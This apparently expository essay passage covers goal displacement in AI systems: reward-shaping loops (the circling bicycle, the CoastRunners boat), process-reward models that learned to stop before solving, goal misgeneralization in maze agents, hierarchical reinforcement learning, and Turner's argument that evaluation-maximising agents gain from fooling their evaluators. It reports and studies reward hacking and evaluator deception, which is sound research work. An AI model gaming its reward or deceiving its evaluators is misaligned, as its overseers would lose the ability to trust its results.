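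The usual reply, which also applied to the AI settling the Riemann hypothesis, is that understanding what the designers intended doesn't make a system adopt their intention. Rob Bensinger put this point in the title of his 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. People, for example, know that evolution favoured sexual desire because it leads to children, but they still use contraception.

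This reply answers the idea that intelligence alone would correct the goal, but it doesn't fully answer Loosemore's proposal, because his constraints would help determine which plan the system chooses, not just inform it of people's wishes. The difficulty is then to build constraints that give the objections of the people in the kitchen more weight than picking strawberries quickly.

### Agents that maximise an evaluation

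Alex Turner criticised a related structure in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022). He argues that an agent built to find the plan that scores highest under some evaluation procedure, such as a model of a wise person's judgement, has a reason to look for plans that the procedure overrates. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother's opinion of how hard he works. The second child benefits from fooling her. Turner would rather have an agent whose values shape its thinking directly, so that it never looks for ways to deceive an evaluator.

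One reply is that a planner has to compare plans, but it can use a score to do so without making the score its goal. Such a planner gains nothing by inflating the score, just as a hospital robot gains nothing from a false scan if it treats scans only as evidence of delivery.

That removes the motive for cheating but not all of the danger. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is disastrous but gets the highest possible score. An agent that considers 10 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one. An agent that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and will choose it unless something else reveals the error. A wide search can therefore exploit a flaw by accident. Limiting the search or checking the chosen plan by a different method would help.

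### Tests in running systems

Most of these arguments have little experimental support. In *CogPrime Overview*, Goertzel (2012) offers a "qualitative argument" that a completed CogPrime with a modest amount of experience would reach human-level intelligence. A later book by Goertzel and colleagues describes how a completed system might respond to a request to build something new out of blocks. Developers have since been rebuilding OpenCog as OpenCog Hyperon, but a new framework doesn't by itself show whether ubergoals stay stable or subgoals stay useful.

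NARS has several working implementations. *DriftScript* (2026) provides a programming language for one current version, which makes decisions using an expectation value like the one in the charging example. Hahm and colleagues describe a NARS-controlled car with two goals, to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians. When a pedestrian appears, the second goal produces a goal to brake and evidence against driving on. This illustrates how NARS can settle a conflict between goals, but both original goals remain in place.

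Xu found a fault in how NARS had handled things to avoid. Programmers often represented "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Suppose pressing a button is followed by no hurt 90% of the time, but by hurt 70% of the time when a light is on. From the first belief, NARS derives a goal to press the button, as if pressing prevented the hurt. It may press even when the light is on, because 90% is stronger support than 70%.

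The derivation doesn't account for what would happen if the system didn't press. Xu solves this by representing events to avoid as "anti-goals". If pressing leads to hurt, pressing becomes an anti-goal too. The system gets a positive goal to press only if it has learned that not pressing leads to hurt and pressing doesn't.

Xu tested this in four small simulations, each lasting 160 cycles. For the first 80 cycles the system pressed or didn't press at random, and after that it followed the goals it had derived:

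| What happens after the light | The system's aim | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Food comes if it presses | Get food | Press |
| Hurt comes if it presses | Avoid hurt | Not press |
| Hurt comes unless it presses | Avoid hurt | Press |
| Food comes unless it presses | Get food | Not press |

In the second half, the system kept collecting food in both food cases and avoided almost all further hurt in the other two. Xu used a minimal system built for these cases, so the results show that the rules work as intended but not how they would perform in a full version of NARS.

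The repair is also incomplete. If food followed the light regardless of what the system did, the belief that pressing is followed by food would still produce a goal to press. Ordinary goals need the same comparison between acting and not acting that Xu requires for prevention.

None of the four simulations tested Wang's claim about independence, because the original goal stayed active until the end. A direct test would remove the goal of getting food after the system had learned to press, then count how many more times it pressed and check whether this made it slower to achieve a new goal.

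## Reinforcement learners that came to prefer the means to the end

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. It gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to collect more reward over time. Most systems also discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

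If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained agent may never reach it and so may never learn anything. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for useful steps, a practice known as reward shaping. This is risky because a reward gives a means some value of its own. It comes close to installing a subgoal as a top-level goal, which Yudkowsky told programmers not to do.

### The bicycle and the boat

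Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle while steering it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point, according to a passage of theirs that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

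The bicycle earns a reward on the half of each circle that brings it closer to the goal, and the other half takes it back without penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 per metre gained, the goal is a kilometre away, and the circle has a radius of 30 metres. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 in total. Each lap earns about 60, so without discounting, the circling bicycle passes that total on its 17th lap and can keep earning more.

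The best-known case of this kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI included in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the program raced.

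The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

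Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. That description is fair if finishing the race is the task, but the program was never given that task. OpenAI's researchers wanted it to finish the race but trained it on the score, which they took as a sign that it was doing so. It scored very well. Eurisko's war-game fleets exploited loopholes in much the same way, although in the war game the score was the actual goal.

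### Why a small bonus can beat a large prize

The attraction of a loop depends on how much weight the program gives to the future. Suppose that a checkpoint on a racecourse pays 1 each time the program passes it, and that the program can loop back to it in 10 steps. Finishing the race pays 10, and the finish is 20 steps beyond the checkpoint. With γ = 0.99, the two plans are worth the following at the moment of the first visit:

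looping for ever: 1 + 0.99^10 + 0.99^20 + … = 1/(1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 10.5

finishing: 1 + 10 × 0.99^20 ≈ 9.2

The program does better to loop, although the prize for finishing is ten times the bonus. A different discount changes the result:

| γ | Looping for ever | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.999 | 100.5 | 10.8 |

The more weight the program gives to future rewards, the more strongly it favours the loop. A longer predictive horizon can prevent a subgoal stomp, but it doesn't help here, because each visit to the checkpoint is rewarded in itself and a program that looks further ahead can expect more visits.

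Designers could raise the reward for finishing. Finishing becomes the better plan once that reward exceeds about 11.6 at γ = 0.99, or about 101 at γ = 0.999. To choose a safe figure, they would have to know about every loop in the environment, and OpenAI hadn't foreseen the one in the lagoon.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the added reward and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the program moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

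F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen's slides illustrate this with a row of four positions leading to a goal, without discounting. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The program can then gain 1 by stepping forward and back, and can repeat this indefinitely. If the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still adds 3, but a step back subtracts 3, so the two steps total −2, as they did before any shaping.

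The same thing happens on a path of any length. If the program passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, its shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes: every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Without discounting, an agent that loops back to its starting state earns Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0.

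With discounting, a single loop earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀), which isn't quite zero, but this makes no difference in the long run. If the program never finishes, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero, so its shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever it does. A program that finishes gets the same total, as long as the finished state has a potential of 0. Shaping therefore can't make one plan better than another.

On the racecourse, the designer could replace the bonus with a potential that is 0 before the program has passed the checkpoint, 1 afterwards, and 0 again at the finish. Passing the checkpoint for the first time then earns 0.99. Every later step costs 0.01, and the last step, which ends the race, costs 1. These amounts cancel out over time:

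| Added reward | Looping for ever | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every visit to the checkpoint | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| Potential of 1 after the checkpoint | 0 | 8.2 |

The program still gets an early sign that it is on the right track, but a second visit earns it nothing.

Klassen also gives the general proof, in which shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their order. This holds for any policy the program might follow afterwards, so a policy that is nearly the best with shaping is also nearly the best without it. Ng and colleagues proved that an added reward without the potential form can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

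A potential can also reward subgoals. In one test from the slides, the program has to cross a grid and pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps from the start to the goal. If t is 50, each new flag raises the potential by 10. Going back to an old flag earns nothing because n doesn't change.

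Many reinforcement learners store an estimate of the long-run value of each action, and they have to start from some first guess. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner that uses the potentials as its first guess makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential is therefore only an initial estimate that experience can correct, like the programmers' affirmations in *Creating Friendly AI*. Experience can't correct an ordinary bonus in this way, because the learner does receive more reward each time it returns to the checkpoint.

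### What the theorem leaves unprotected

Under the theorem, adding potentials preserves whatever policy was best under the original reward, even a bad one. The boat's original reward was its score, so potentials for progress around the course would have helped the program only while it was learning, and the lagoon would still have been the best place to go. OpenAI would have had to change the reward itself to fix this, for instance by rewarding the boat for finishing the race. It instead suggested learning from human demonstrations or occasional human feedback, since almost anyone who plays the game tries to complete the course.

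The theorem also compares policies but doesn't guarantee that a program will find the best one. A badly chosen potential leads the program to explore in the wrong places, and training may end before experience corrects the mistake.

Many designers don't use potentials. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simpler shaping rewards without this guarantee. Such rewards evidently often work, but designers have to find any loops by watching what the robot does.

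The theorem also covers only the environment in which the reward applies. A program can learn an excellent policy there and still behave badly elsewhere, even if nobody rewarded it for a means to the end.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

The bicycle problem came back when developers used reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematical problems. Developers can reward a correct final answer, which a simple program can verify, or reward each step of the reasoning using a process reward model, which is a separate model trained to score steps. In principle, its scores show where an argument went wrong, which a single reward at the end doesn't.

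DeepSeek's 2025 account of its reasoning model R1 lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such failures. They trained a process reward model on a large set of reasoning steps that people had marked correct or incorrect, then used its scores to train three language models.

One response from their training runs shows the difficulty. The problem was to rotate one complex number around another, and the response had three steps of thinking about the method followed by six steps of solution:

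| Part of the response | Score of each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.97, 0.75, 0.99 | 2.71 |
| Solution | 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32 | −0.17 |

The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. The first thinking step gets 2.54, the total for the whole response, and becomes more likely. The fourth step, where the solution begins, scored 0.90 but gets −0.17 because of the mistakes after it, so it becomes less likely. The response would have totalled 2.71 if the model had stopped before attempting the solution. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained in this way did learn to produce thinking steps without solving anything.

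A correct solution would easily have outscored the shortcut, since six good steps at 0.90 each would have brought the total to about 8.1. The shortcut scores higher only while the model still makes many mistakes, as it does at the start of training. But once the model stops attempting solutions, it gets no practice at them.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so a response is worth only as much as its worst step. Adding more steps that score well raises a sum but not a minimum. In the example, the worst step scored −0.70. That step and all the steps before it get this value, since they led to the mistake, and the steps after it get 0. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softer version that counts every step but gives low scores more weight than high ones.

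Stopping early can still increase the reward, however, because the three thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, far better than −0.70. Cheng and colleagues list responses with only one step, or none, among the forms of cheating they observed. They changed another part of the training calculation to discourage one-step responses.

With the minimum of the step scores, models trained only on those scores reached about the same accuracy as models trained on verified answers, in 30% of the training steps. With the sum, training collapsed almost at once. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B combined step scores with about 10% verified answers and averaged 53.3% on five sets of mathematical problems. Training on verified answers could also fail, because the checking program accepted some long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and these could ruin a model within five updates.

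Another repair, based on the rule of Ng and colleagues, would be to set the potential of a partial solution to the estimated chance that the model will go on to reach the right answer. If three steps of thinking raise this chance from 40% to 50%, they earn about 0.1 in total, and splitting them into thirty steps wouldn't earn any more. A model that then stopped without an answer would lose everything it had gained, because a finished response has a potential of 0. But this works only if the model is also rewarded for the right answer. The potentials cancel out, so the original reward determines which behaviour is best, and when step scores are the only reward, there is no original reward for the theorem to preserve.

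### Keys that nobody rewarded

The bicycle, the boat and the language models all pursued things that brought them reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program that pursued a means it had never been rewarded for.

One experiment used a maze game adapted from an idea of Matthew Barnett's. The maze contains keys and chests. When the program reaches a key, it adds the key to its inventory. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up one key. The program gets a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

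The program was a neural network whose only input was the game's screen. Its training normally covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps. In the test mazes it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the episode doing this while chests remained unopened.

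The average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training. But Langosco and colleagues don't report how many spare keys the program collected, and the gap in reward is a poor substitute for a count, because the two kinds of maze may also differ in how many chests the program can open. Their evidence that the program preferred keys is mainly their description of its behaviour.

In "goal misgeneralization", a program keeps its skills in a new environment, such as finding its way through a maze, but uses them as if it were pursuing a different goal. OpenAI's boat scored very well on the reward it had been given, whereas the program in the maze scored badly on a reward that correctly described what its designers wanted. A better description of the goal would therefore not have helped the maze program.

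The reward adjusts a network of this kind during training, but the trained network doesn't contain the reward and goes on acting without it. The maze program has no stored statement that keys are for opening chests, so it can't check that link the way Yudkowsky's AI would.

### What the program may have learned

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the program learned to collect as many keys as possible and to visit chests from time to time. They think keys may have been easier to learn about because the program collected keys more often than it opened chests. It can't open a chest until it has found a key, so at any point in training it has collected at least as many keys as it has opened chests.

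The program tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which suggests that the sight of a key attracted it. A simpler explanation for its detours in the test mazes is that it had learned an order of work, such as "first collect the keys, then open the chests", which would have worked well in training. But a program that only followed this order would have turned to the chests once the maze held no more keys.

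The maze program might also have had a rough estimate that a key leads to a reward, which was correct in training but became wrong when keys were plentiful. The fault would then be a stale link rather than goal displacement. For the hospital robot, supplying the missing information showed which of the two faults it had. The maze program already had the number of chests on its screen and didn't use it, which looks like goal displacement. But it may never have learned to compare the number of chests with the number of keys, because it didn't need to in training.

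The agent also had little incentive to be efficient. Its discount factor was 0.999 per step, so a 20-step detour to a useless key would reduce the value of the remaining chests by only about 2%. Even if some training mazes had contained spare keys, training would have only weakly discouraged the agent from collecting them.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that it may be a mistake to look for one goal inside such a network. In CoinRun, a game with a coin at the right-hand end of every training level, the program learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. The network had two outputs, one that chose actions and one that estimated how much reward was coming. The estimate was highest just in front of the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues let the program pass through this wall, it did so in all 114 trials in which it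 reached the wall, moving away from the place its own estimate rated highest. The two outputs had learned different substitutes for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to decide whether a program is pursuing a goal. They compare how probable its path would be if it were seeking some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed set of reactions. They tested this on artificial paths in a small grid. The method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking for a path that went efficiently to the wrong place, and 7% for one that wandered randomly after starting from an unfamiliar place. They didn't apply the method to keys and chests, and they note that it quickly becomes too much to compute in large environments.

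### More varied training

If the program chased keys because keys were always useful in training, then training it on mazes with spare keys should correct the behaviour. The amount of variation needed differs greatly between tasks. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another task, the program had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position, the program kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

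Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt keys and chests as a smaller grid game. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of test-type mazes in the training from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the program kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of its training mazes had spare keys.

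Including a few mazes with spare keys in training may not be enough to stop a program from learning to chase keys. Suppose that the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and that chasing keys lowers the program's reward by 0.4 in mazes with spare keys and has no effect on it elsewhere. If 1% of the mazes have spare keys, the program's average reward is only 0.004 below the best possible. Training never reaches a perfect policy, so it may well stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when the proportion of such mazes is no larger than the shortfall in average reward allowed in training, there is always some policy that is good enough in training and fully pursues the wrong goal afterwards. It doesn't follow that training will find that policy.

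One remedy is to choose the training mazes by regret, the difference between the best reward possible in a maze and the reward the program gets. A second process, called the adversary, looks for mazes with high regret and gives the program more of them. If the program chases keys, the adversary can concentrate on mazes with spare keys, where the regret is 0.4 instead of 0.004. In theory, a program that keeps its worst-case regret close to the minimum will do nearly as well as possible on any later mix of mazes of the same general kind.

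In practice the adversary has to estimate the regret. One common method takes the program's best score so far in a maze and subtracts its recent average. This method failed in the keys-and-chests mazes. If the program has never opened more than one of the three chests in a maze, and still opens one on average, the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is two chests. One advanced version of the adversary, which also edits mazes to make similar ones, did worse with this estimate than ordinary training.

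When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave that version the true regret, which they could calculate because the mazes were small, the program learned to pursue the chests even when only one training maze in 100,000 had spare keys. If none did, the remedy would work only if the adversary could create such mazes through its edits. The remedy also requires the reward to be correct in unusual mazes. It would not have helped with the boat, because the reward itself was wrong in the lagoon.

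More varied mazes removed the preference for keys without any change to the reward, which suggests that the preference comes from the mix of training mazes and isn't built into this kind of network. But the designers could include mazes with spare keys because they already knew what might go wrong. An adversary can find such mazes without that knowledge, as long as the set of possible mazes includes them and someone can measure how much better the program could have done.

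### Food, love and reproductive fitness

Langosco and colleagues compare their programs with people. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but people care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. Rich food was once scarce, and eating it usually helped people to survive and have children. Keys were similarly scarce in the training mazes, and collecting them helped the programs to open chests. People still want rich food where it is plentiful, often to the point of harming themselves.

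Such desires needn't be a defect. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Satinder Singh and others, who found that a learner with limited experience or computing power often does better on the true measure when trained on a substitute for it. An animal that had to work out how each meal would affect its descendants would probably do worse than one that was simply hungry.

The main objection to the comparison is that natural selection selects genes over many generations and doesn't train an individual brain towards fitness during its lifetime. No human brain began with fitness as its top-level goal and then lost it, so the human case isn't strictly goal displacement. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have wanted it. And natural selection can't add unusual situations to the environment in advance, the way Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their mazes. Human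 history therefore shows that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want another, but it gives little evidence of how often training a network will do the same.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to the maze experiment. The program could see the chests throughout training and received a reward every time it opened one, but it still went out of its way to collect keys.

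## Hierarchical reinforcement learning: managers that set goals for workers

The maze program learned to chase keys by accident. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, designers deliberately train one part of a system, the worker, to pursue a means for its own sake. Another part, the manager, learns from the reward for the whole task and chooses the worker's next goal.

The division makes long tasks easier to learn. If the hospital robot adjusts its motors 20 times a second, a 20-minute errand involves 24,000 choices. A manager that gives an order every 30 seconds makes only 40, so it can learn much sooner which ones helped. The worker plans only the 600 choices that follow each order.

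### Paying for obedience

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton trained a hierarchy of managers to find a goal in a maze. They repeatedly divided the maze into quarters, down to single squares, and assigned a manager to each area at every level. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west into the next area, or to search for the goal inside the current one. Only the lowest level moved through the maze.

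Under "reward hiding", a manager rewards its worker for carrying out an order even if the order was a mistake. A worker that disobeys gets no reward, even if it achieves the manager's own goal. Suppose an untrained manager gives a useful order one time in ten. If the worker's reward depended on the whole task, obedience would go unrewarded nine times out of ten. With reward hiding, the worker can become good at crossing a maze before the system has ever found the goal. Managers learn only from occasions when the levels below obeyed, so they don't credit an order with a result that came from ignoring it.

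The worker therefore has a subgoal as its top-level goal, a design Yudkowsky told programmers to avoid. The damage is limited because the goal lasts only as long as the order. If the patient goes home, a manager with that information can send the robot elsewhere, and the worker will follow the new order. But if the order is only to reach the ward, nothing in the worker's goal makes it protect the vial on the way.

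Dayan and Hinton compared their system with ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for every action in every position without a hierarchy. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, such as searching for the goal in the wrong area, but later it learned much faster. When they moved the goal, the system took a while to stop searching the old place, but then explored efficiently because the workers still knew their way around. They warn that they made little effort to tune the settings.

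The system also learned some poor routes. From one square it went north although south was better, because of where the boundaries between areas fell. More seriously, a manager's only input is the area the agent is in, but what happens next may depend on other details. The hospital robot had the same problem when "on the ward" covered both the corridor and the locked storeroom.

### A room with two doors

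In the late 1990s Thomas Dietterich developed MAXQ, a method in which the designer lays out the subtasks and the system learns how to do each one. Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, illustrates it with a taxi that has to fetch a passenger and deliver them. Every action costs 1 and a delivery earns 20. MAXQ splits the value of starting a subtask into two parts:

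value of starting a subtask = reward during the subtask + reward for finishing the parent task afterwards

From one position, a taxi takes 2 actions to fetch its passenger and 8 more to deliver them. With a reward of −1 per action and 20 for delivery, the value of fetching is −2 + (20 − 8) = 10. The part of the system that learns to fetch needs only the −2, so it can ignore the passenger's destination. The taxi can also use the same driving routine for fetching and delivering.

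This separation causes trouble when a subtask can end in more than one place. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal elsewhere in the building:

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Far | 6 | 4 | 10 |

A worker told only to leave the room as quickly as possible takes the nearest door, even if the robot's whole trip then takes 15 steps instead of 10. Dietterich calls this result "recursively optimal" because each subtask is done as well as possible by its own measure, given how the subtasks below it behave. A "hierarchically optimal" policy achieves the best overall result that the hierarchy allows, which here is 10 steps. Even that may not be the best possible result, because a hierarchy can rule out good routes, for example by requiring the robot to visit a charging dock before every trip.

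The fix is to give the worker a value for each exit. If the near door has a value of −12 and the far door −4, the worker compares −3 − 12 = −15 for the near door with −6 − 4 = −10 for the far door, and takes the far door. The values don't have to be exact, since from this starting point the worker will take the far door whenever its value is more than 3 higher than the near door's.

Designers can guess the exit values, or the system can learn them. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed starting with guesses, solving the whole task, using the solution to correct the guesses, and repeating. Dietterich reports that this finds a hierarchically optimal policy but isn't always faster than solving the task without a hierarchy.

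Exit values also make the worker harder to reuse. Suppose that half the time the goal is somewhere else, 4 steps from the near door and 12 from the far one:

| What the worker knows | Steps to the first goal | Steps to the second goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it should leave the room | 15 | 7 | 11 |
| The exit values for the first goal | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| The exit values for the current goal | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |

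Here, out-of-date exit values are worse than none. To use current values, the worker has to learn what to do in each square for each goal. In a room of 30 squares with 50 possible goals, that means learning 1,500 cases instead of 30.

Dietterich generally prefers the reusable worker, because learning is much faster when subtasks can ignore irrelevant details. In one navigation task, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning when it ignored these details, and much more slowly when it didn't. But in another maze, with almost nothing to ignore, MAXQ learned about ten times as fast as ordinary Q-learning but had to store 52,043 values, more than three times as many.

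Designers can also compromise by giving a subtask only the details that matter to it, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out. The choice of door depends only on the difference between the two exit values, so many of the 50 goals may call for the same behaviour. Alternatively, designers can replace "leave the room" with two subtasks, "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door", and let the manager choose between them. The worker then has 60 cases to learn, which serve every goal because each subtask ends in only one place.

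Designers can also go wrong when they define what counts as finishing a subtask. In one of Dietterich's examples, a robot has to go from a left-hand room to a goal in a right-hand room. If the right-hand room's subtask counts either reaching the goal or leaving the room as success, the robot will leave from most squares, because a door is closer than the goal. The left-hand room's subtask then sends it back, and it moves between the rooms forever, completing a subtask each time. Counting only the goal as success in the right-hand room fixes this.

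MAXQ normally runs a subtask until it ends, even if the reason for it has lapsed. Dietterich tried making the system choose again from the top of the hierarchy after every action, much as PLANEX tested its kernels before each step. In the navigation task, this shortened the average route by one action, but the routes found by ordinary Q-learning were still about one action shorter. The system also had to learn values for every state at every level, including states where it would normally never reconsider.

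### When the levels learn together

In MAXQ, people supply the subtasks. If the manager has to learn which orders to give while the worker is still learning to carry them out, the worker's response to a given order keeps changing.

Suppose a simulated four-legged robot is still clumsy, and the manager's order "go forward 3 metres" moves it only 1 metre. After more practice, the same order moves it 3 metres. If the manager keeps learning from its old records, it will underestimate what its orders can achieve, but discarding them means it needs far more practice.

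Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewrite the manager's orders in the old records. The manager orders changes in the position of the robot's body and limbs, and the worker loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target. Before reusing a record, the system looks for an order that would make the current worker likely to repeat the old movements. It tries ten candidates: the original order, the change that actually took place, and eight random variations on that change. For example, "go forward 3 metres" might become "go forward 1 metre". The simulated robots learned to push a block out of the way and to use a block as a bridge. This took a few million steps of experience, which the researchers equate to a few days of real time.

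*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) trains each manager as if its worker were already perfect. If the manager orders the worker to go to A and the worker ends up at B, the system records that the manager ordered B. Even if the worker later changes, the record stays valid as long as the worker can still reach B.

But a manager that learned only from such records would never learn that some orders are impossible. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away, the worker can take 5 steps per order, and the manager loses 1 point for each order that doesn't reach the goal. With the sensible plan of four short orders, the manager loses 3 points. If it wrongly predicts that the worker could go straight to the goal, it expects to lose no points by ordering that. The worker stops after 5 steps, but the system records an order to go 5 steps, so the record doesn't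 correct the manager's prediction.

Levy and colleagues therefore added "subgoal testing". *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) describes this as penalising the manager if the worker can't reach a subgoal within a set number of attempts. A penalty of 5 would make the direct order worse than the four short ones. The penalty depends on what the worker can do now, so it may also discourage the manager from choosing subgoals that the worker could reach after more training.

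In all of Levy and colleagues' tasks, three-level agents outperformed two-level agents, which outperformed one-level agents. Their method also outperformed Nachum and colleagues' method on three simulated robot tasks. Levy and colleagues made these comparisons themselves, but the 2020 path-planning work also found subgoal testing and both kinds of rewritten record useful.

Old experience remained a problem. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) calls it a "prominent challenge" and objects that records rewritten in Levy's way fit the worker as it was when it made the movements, not as it is now. For example, a worker that once reached B may have changed so much that it no longer can.

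Other systems use "options", each of which is a policy for part of a task together with a rule for when to stop. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh developed the original version in the late 1990s, and programmers usually supplied its options. Later systems learned the options along with the manager's choices. Nachum and colleagues note that learned options often collapse, either into options that stop after every step or into a single option that runs for the whole task.

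The hierarchy can collapse in two ways without losing any reward. A manager that chooses again at every step can do anything a longer option could, and an option that handles the whole task leaves the manager with nothing to decide. The reward depends on the result, regardless of how the levels divide the work. Designers therefore add terms to the training objective that favour several distinct options of useful length. For example, they might penalise each switch between options, but too large a penalty favours an option that never stops.

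Option collapse was still a concern when *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) discussed it as part of a navigation design. By 2026, language-model agents were also handing parts of a job to other agents, usually with instructions in ordinary language.

### What a subgoal has to carry with it

The worker in the two-door room wasted only five steps, but a more capable worker could do much more harm. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent that tries only to make money. The sub-agent might suggest plans that seem merely profitable but would destroy the world to make more money.

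They argue that a subgoal needs to "point back" to the main goal. An agent that builds houses can have a part that works on stairs, but that part should care about stairs only as parts of houses. Keeping the subgoal small is difficult. If the part working on stairs has to consider the entire house, the agent contains a second house-builder and has saved no work. If that part gets a simpler measure of success, it may try to convince the rest of the system that the stairs are good instead of building good stairs.

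Demski and Garrabrant think this may be manageable for subgoals an agent sets explicitly. They worry more about problems the agent can't divide further and has to solve by trial and error. A wide enough search might find a solution that is itself an agent, with a goal that only resembles the one it was meant to serve.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned part of the argument about sub-agents in a comment on its online version, *Subsystem Alignment* (2018). He thought it assumed that a sub-agent would pursue its goal over the long term. He rarely thinks about his overall goals when he writes a post, but he also doesn't do everything possible to perfect it. A subgoal might come with a time limit, a restricted set of actions, or a rule to use only familiar methods, so that the agent checks anything unusual against its overall goals first. Levy's workers already have a limited number of attempts.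 A time limit wouldn't protect the insulin vial, though, because the robot can break it in a second.

In a 2025 post on LessWrong, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that subgoals naturally have limits of this kind. Their example is someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done, but a melted oven would be a problem while they are still out getting cocoa powder, and so would eggs broken in the rush to the shop. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore implicitly includes not ruining anything else needed for the cake.

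A restaurant chef baking one cake doesn't know what later customers will order, so the chef should avoid wasting any ingredient. Other chefs use the same kitchen, so the eggs should go back where those chefs will look. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost any dish, so the chef has reason to keep them available to everyone. The usual fear is that an agent will hoard such resources because they are useful for so many goals.

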